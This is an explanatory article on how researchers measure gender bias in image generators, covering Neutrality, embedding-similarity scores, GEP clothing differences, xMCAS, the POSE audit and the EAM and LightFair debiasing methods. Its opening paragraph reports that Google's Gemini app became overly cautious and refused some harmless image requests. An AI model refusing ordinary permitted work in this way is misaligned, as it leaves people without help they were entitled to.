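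Google ran into this problem in February 2024, when users found that its Gemini app produced images of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Google paused Gemini's images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The app had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan still defended variety for open prompts such as "football players", but said that prompts about particular historical or cultural settings should produce accurate images. That August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return, starting with paying users in English.

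A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites the episode's altered pictures of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Among other requirements, it requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise historical accuracy. It leaves to later guidance how agencies might apply these rules to other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

Measuring historical accuracy also requires a reference, and a good one is often hard to find. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compiles the race or gender make-up of 756 groups of participants in real events. This doesn't work for everyday life, because there are far fewer records of who took part.

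*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) compares 30,000 images from three generators with GPT-4o's estimates of the plausible shares of men and women for prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". The images cover 100 activities and ten periods. Measured against these estimates, one generator, FLUX.1 Schnell, drew too many men even for cooking, which GPT-4o estimated was mostly women's work until the twentieth century. For education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, it leaned towards women, although GPT-4o estimated mostly men.

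GPT-4o's estimates had an average error of 4.6 points in the three subject areas where the researchers could check them against historical data. The other areas had no such check, so small gaps there may come from errors in the estimates. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić present the estimates as a starting point, not as the correct way to depict the past.

An audit of gender-neutral prompts should leave out historical scenes or give them their own targets, because a generator could otherwise improve its parity score by producing historically inaccurate images, such as images of female popes.

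### Why Neutrality can't use a target

Some scores can use any reference distribution. *INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image generators, measures the gap between the generated shares and reference shares, which can come from official statistics, and divides it by the largest gap possible for that reference. The target therefore affects both the gap and the number it is divided by. A generator can miss a target of 90% women by up to 90 points, but it can miss parity by at most 50. If the gap is measured by total variation, a 40-point shortfall of women would score 0.44 against the 90% workforce target and 0.8 against parity.

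The neutrality formula contains only the counts, so a researcher cannot supply a reference distribution. In the receptionist example, the generator that matches the workforce scores 0.05 and the one at parity scores 0.33, whichever standard the researcher prefers.

Researchers can also calculate Neutrality for the workforce itself, as Sathe and colleagues did for broad job sectors, but a generator with the same score may still not match the workforce's gender shares. The score ignores which gender is in the majority, so a generator that draws 90% men would score the same as a workforce that is 90% women, even though its share of women is 80 points too low.

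## What scores based on counting people leave out

Chakraborty and colleagues prompted FLUX.1 for separate pictures of a man and a woman working as janitors. In one pair that started from the same random noise, the man is mopping, while the woman is posing with her arms crossed.

A generator that drew fifty pairs like this one would get the same bias and Neutrality scores as a generator that gave everyone a mop. To detect gender-to-context bias and other unequal treatment, researchers have developed measures that compare whole images, clothes and actions, or image quality.

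### Which gender the neutral images resemble

One approach checks whether the images from a neutral prompt look more like those from a masculine prompt or those from a feminine one. It compares the images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from pictures. Similar pictures usually get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, we can measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

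Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, applied this to three versions of Stable Diffusion, extending a conference paper from 2024. They wrote prompts in sets of three, such as "a person in a park", "a woman in a park" and "a man in a park", and started all three images from the same noise. The difference between the two average similarities shows which way the neutral images lean:

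masculine lean = average cos(neutral, masculine) − average cos(neutral, feminine)

The study used about 73,000 sets of prompts. Most came from captions in four picture collections, and the rest were sentences ChatGPT wrote about professions. The table shows the similarities for Stable Diffusion 2.1, measured with CLIP and with DINO, a second embedding model trained on unlabeled pictures.

| Source of prompts | DINO, neutral–feminine | DINO, neutral–masculine | CLIP, neutral–feminine | CLIP, neutral–masculine |
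|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC captions | 0.527 | 0.566 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| COCO captions | 0.556 | 0.575 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| TextCaps captions | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| Flickr30k captions | 0.544 | 0.555 | 0.823 | 0.813 |
| Professions | 0.521 | 0.548 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that neutral prompts consistently produce images closer to the masculine ones. With the embedding models DINO and ResNet-50, this is true for all 15 combinations of generator version and prompt source. With CLIP, it is true for only nine, because images from the COCO and Flickr30k prompts are slightly closer to the feminine ones on all three generator versions. Since every embedding model processed the same images, the disagreement must come from the embedding models.

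This method's big advantage is that nobody has to assign a gender to any picture. The prompts already identify the masculine and feminine sets, and the neutral images need no label. A picture of a welder behind a mask can therefore stay in the sample. The comparison covers the background as well as the person.

A method that compares image embeddings inherits the biases of the embedding model. If that model was trained on data in which most pictures of "a person" show men, it may place neutral and masculine images close together for reasons unrelated to the generator. CLIP is a particular concern because Stable Diffusion uses versions of CLIP to encode prompts, so the generator and the measure may share a bias.

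The method also combines the number of men and women shown with differences in how they are depicted. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.6 if they show the same gender and 0.5 if they don't. Suppose also that the generator depicts women and men identically in every other way. If 70% of its neutral images show men, their average similarity is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 to the masculine images and 0.53 to the feminine images. The masculine lean of 0.04 comes entirely from the number of men. Separating the two effects would require gender labels for the neutral images, which the method was meant to avoid.

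Wu, Nakashima and Garcia also looked for specific objects in the pictures, which makes the results easier to interpret. For each object, they calculated the share of its appearances that came from masculine prompts, adjusted for the number of prompts. A score of 1 means the object appeared only with masculine prompts, and 0 only with feminine ones. In images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from Flickr30k captions, "baseball team" scored 0.91, "salad" 0.22 and "family" 0.11.

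Most of the differences were in things the prompt didn't mention. Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for both genders, except with the COCO captions. COCO supplied about 70% of the prompts, so smaller differences would have been easier to detect there. The researchers suggest that users name the objects they want, which leaves the generator less to fill in based on the person's gender.

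### Gender Presentation Differences

An earlier score, GEP, compares the clothes that women and men wear in generated images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, use the word "difference" instead of "bias" because they don't assume that women and men should wear ties or dresses equally often.

The study used 15 items of clothing and 16 settings, such as "riding a bike". For each setting, the generator made five images from a prompt for "a woman" and five from a prompt for "a man", or 80 images per gender. Three online workers checked every image for every item, and the majority answer counted.

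The score then takes three steps. The first is to calculate how often each item appears for each gender. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, 9% of the women and 23% of the men wore slacks. The next step is to subtract the men's share from the women's, which gives 0.09 − 0.23 = −0.14 for slacks and 0.09 − 0 = 0.09 for dresses. The 15 differences together form the GEP vector. The last step is to remove the signs and take the average:

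GEP = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ − mⱼ|

Here n is the number of items, and wⱼ and mⱼ are the shares of women and men wearing item j. For Stable Diffusion, the absolute values of the 15 differences add up to 1.00, so the score is 1.00/15 = 0.07. A score of 0 would mean that each item appeared equally often on women and men.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which the prompt named the item, as in "a man in a dress jumping into the air".

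| Generator | GEP, clothes not named | GEP, clothes named |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

CogView2 has the smallest difference in one test and the largest in the other. Its small difference in the first is partly due to poor image quality, because the workers could recognise fewer clothes in its pictures. The same problem gave CoDi a high Neutrality score.

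Chance also affects scores in the first test. If we treat the 80 images per gender as independent, a generator with Stable Diffusion's mix of clothes and no gender difference would still score about 0.03. Scores in the second test are well above what chance would produce, and some of the gaps are very large. DALL-E 2, for example, drew the requested dress on 99% of women and 11% of men.

GEP can also show whether pictures from a neutral prompt look more like those from the male or the female version. Zhang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 20 pictures each of "a lawyer", "a female lawyer" and "a male lawyer", and compared how often suits, shirts, ties and glasses appeared. The difference from the neutral pictures was 0.35 for the female lawyers and 0.13 for the male ones. With 20 pictures per prompt, two sets made from the same prompt could differ by about 0.13 by chance if each item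 appeared in half the pictures. The difference for the male lawyers may therefore be due to chance, but the female lawyers were clearly dressed differently from the unspecified ones.

Hand-labelling clothes is slow, so the researchers tried to automate it. CLIP's similarity scores worked poorly because they depended on the wearer's gender. For pictures containing jeans, the average score differed by 0.013 between women and men, about a third of the 0.040 difference between pictures with and without jeans. As a result, three women in jeans and one without could score about the same as four men in jeans. Training a small classifier for each item of clothing on CLIP's embeddings reduced this problem. The resulting scores ranked all six combinations of generator and test in the same order as the human labels.

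### xMCAS and non-binary prompts

The comparisons so far have two reference points, women and men. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) add a third in *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)* by including prompts for "a non-binary person".

Their starting point is an older score, MCAS, which measures whether a concept such as "nurse" is closer to masculine or feminine examples in CLIP's embeddings. The basic calculation is

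association = average cos(concept, masculine) − average cos(concept, feminine)

The concept and the gendered examples can each be generated pictures or text, which gives four combinations. MCAS is the sum of the associations measured in these combinations. A positive value means a masculine lean and a negative value a feminine one. Two of the four combinations use the concept only as text, so they don't depend on how the generator drew it.

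xMCAS places each concept on a flat map. The vertical position is the MCAS value, with masculine at the top and feminine at the bottom. The horizontal position is the concept's similarity to the non-binary examples, from 0 to 1. Mandal and colleagues describe the position in two ways.

The polar form keeps MCAS and adds an angle θ for the non-binary association:

θ = arctan( cos(non-binary, concept) / (1 − |MCAS|) + k )

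For DALL-E 2, "CEO" has an MCAS of 0.08 and an angle of 0.46 radians (about 26°). The Euclidean form gives a single number, the distance from the centre of a triangle whose corners are fully masculine, fully feminine and fully non-binary. An unbiased concept would lie at that centre, with an MCAS of 0 and an angle of 18.43°.

The constant k corrects for a bias the researchers found in the non-binary examples. When they prompted DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for non-binary people, the images tended towards stereotypes, and their embeddings were closer to the feminine examples than the masculine ones. They set k to 0.0227, based on the average for these two generators, so anyone testing another generator would have to recalculate it.

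Including non-binary people improves on the two-way count, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The vertical axis is a difference between two similarities, so anything that all pictures of people have in common cancels out. The horizontal axis is a single similarity, so those common features still affect it, and a picture of a CEO may be similar to a picture of a non-binary person simply because both show a person. There is no obvious reason why an unbiased generator should score exactly one third on this axis.

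The published distances are also puzzling. All 22 concepts in the results, including "theodolite" (a surveying instrument), are between 0.45 and 0.65 from the centre on both generators. The formulas don't reproduce these values. For "CEO" on DALL-E 2, the distance calculated from the published MCAS and angle is about 0.13, but the published distance is 0.50. The polar form is safer to use until someone explains the discrepancy.

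### Who does the work in the picture

Checking images against a list of 15 garments can't detect differences in what people are doing, such as a woman posing while a man mops. Chakraborty and colleagues designed their audit, POSE, to find such differences without deciding in advance what to look for.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ on 20 occupations, from electrician (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdresser (92.1%). Each prompt asked for "a realistic photograph" of a man or a woman in the job. Gemini 3.5 Flash then described the person's activity, gaze, expression, posture, clothes and surroundings, with instructions never to mention or infer gender. The researchers used these descriptions to compile a list of visual concepts for each generator, such as "looking at camera". Each list had between 533 and 599 concepts. They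 fixed the lists before comparing women with men, and then had Gemini check every image for every concept.

To summarise the results, they worked out which concepts a generator tends to show more often with women than with men. Each image gets a score for how closely it follows that pattern. For the images of one occupation, the researchers use the pattern from the other 19, so that no occupation defines its own stereotype. They then calculate

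d = average of (woman's score − man's score) / standard deviation of those differences

A d of 0 means no average difference between the woman and the man in a pair. The main results cover what the paper calls structure, which includes activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects, but not clothes or facial expressions.

All four generators tended to show men working and women posing. Women also looked down at their work less often than men and were less likely to have the tools of the job, such as a hose, gavel or mop. PixArt-Σ showed the man working more than the woman in 18 of the 20 occupations. The gap tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, although this trend was not statistically significant for one generator.

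Age differed even more consistently. No prompt mentioned age, but the women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across generators.

The audit includes a noise floor, which is the result that random variation alone would produce. The researchers paired independent images of the same gender and scored them as if they were a woman and a man. This gave a d of 0.00 on every generator, compared with 0.42 to 0.83 for actual woman-man pairs, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

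The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, its answers showed women performing a task 19 percentage points less often than men. Gemini's answers had shown a gap of 6 points. No human annotators checked the images, so we don't know which figure is closer to what people would see.

### Reducing the difference without reversing it

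EAM, the debiasing method from the same study, relies on the fact that a generator forms a picture's layout early, mostly in the first 10% to 25% of the steps. During those steps, EAM follows the average of the generator's predictions for "man" and "woman". It then follows the gender the user requested. As a result, a male janitor and a female janitor can both be shown with a mop.

| Generator | d, standard method | d, with EAM | Job-related gap left | Requested gender recognised with EAM |
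|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

The job-related gap column uses a stricter measure. For each concept, the researchers subtract the gap in plain portraits, with no job mentioned, from the gap in pictures of people at work, then add up the absolute values of the differences. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in d but not in this total, which is one reason d falls almost to 0 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 while 28% of the job-related gap remains.

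When the signs are removed, chance alone can produce a gap in small samples, as with the bias score. The 38% that remains on Stable Diffusion 2.0 is within the range expected from chance. On the other three generators, the remaining gap is 11 to 20 points above the typical chance result, so some of the difference is real.

*Fair Diffusion*, the older debiasing method, shows why both measures are necessary. Judged by d alone, it would have seemed successful on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where it lowered d to 0.02, slightly better than EAM. But the job-related gap grew to 129% of its original size. The method reversed some of the differences instead of removing them. In one pair, the woman mops and the man stands idle.

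EAM also has drawbacks. It closes the gap partly by showing fewer men at work: the share of men at work falls by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, while the share of women at work rises by 3.4 to 10.2 points. It also changes the apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs. Differences in expression and clothing fall by only 13% to 28%, and women wear jewellery slightly more often.

### When one gender gets worse pictures

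A generator might also follow instructions less reliably for one gender. The simplest test is to name a gender in the prompt and count how often the image shows the wrong one. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) does this with prompts about professions and reports the overall error rate and the difference between the rates for women and men.

The overall error rate can hide a large difference between genders. In two sets of results for a method called Prompt-D, the wrong gender appeared about 42% of the time, but the gap between the genders was 40 percentage points in one set and 20 in the other. If the test used equal numbers of prompts for women and men, the error rates were roughly 62% and 23% in the first set, and 52% and 32% in the second.

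The classifier can cause part of such a gap. The study used BLIP-2, which mislabelled women more often than men in the comparison of seven classifiers. At those error rates, a generator that made no mistakes would still appear to have an error gap of about 10 points.

An image generator can also get other parts of the prompt wrong more often for one group. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) collected ratings of how well images matched prompts about people's appearance. Images of women from the prompts it classes as negative got the best ratings, significantly better than images of men. But good average ratings can hide failures on individual prompts. When the prompt was "a woman with narrow lips", the generated women arguably all had larger lips.

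*LightFair* (2025), a debiasing method for Stable Diffusion, treats equal quality as a separate goal from equal numbers. It measures quality by how well an image matches its prompt according to CLIP. During training, it tries to reduce the spread of the groups' quality scores:

quality spread = √[ (1/k) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the similarity between the prompt naming group i and the average embedding of that group's images, and s̄ is the mean of these similarities. With two groups, the spread is half the difference between their similarities. If the similarity is 0.31 for women and 0.29 for men, the spread is 0.01.

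The paper reports inequality in the quality of its test images as Bias-Quality, where lower is better, and separately reports how unequal the numbers are. For gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Bias-Quality was 1.90 before debiasing and 0.99 with *LightFair*. An older method, FinetuneFD, made the numbers of women and men more equal but had a Bias-Quality of 2.31. This suggests that equalizing the numbers can make quality less equal, but the evidence is weak. Over five repetitions, the results varied by ±0.67 for the original generator and ±0.35 for FinetuneFD, so the increase could be due to chance.

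A low Bias-Quality can also mean that the pictures are equally bad for everyone, so it needs to appear next to the average quality. CLIP also may not score pictures of women and men by the same standard. It gave different scores to the same jeans depending on who wore them, and it could do the same with a whole picture.

### What to report beside a neutrality score

Most of these measures need prompts that name a gender, so a researcher must generate a second set of images for the same occupations. The easiest measure to add is the share of images that show the requested gender, reported separately for women and men. Measuring the quality gap requires no new images, but people should rate a sample to check that CLIP isn't causing the difference.

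A few specific gaps in how women and men are depicted are easier to understand than a combined score. A researcher could report how often each gender is shown performing the task, holding the tools of the job or looking at the camera and, for comparison, the gaps between two sets of images of the same gender. Keeping the sign of each gap would show whether a debiasing method had removed the difference or reversed it.

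Embedding comparisons, preferably with several embedding models, are more useful for finding prompts to examine more closely. xMCAS isn't ready to be the main score, but its non-binary prompts are worth including in the second set of images.

A hypothetical entry for janitors might list 50 women and 50 men for the neutral prompt, along with the share shown cleaning when the prompt named a gender, such as 80% of the men and 45% of the women.
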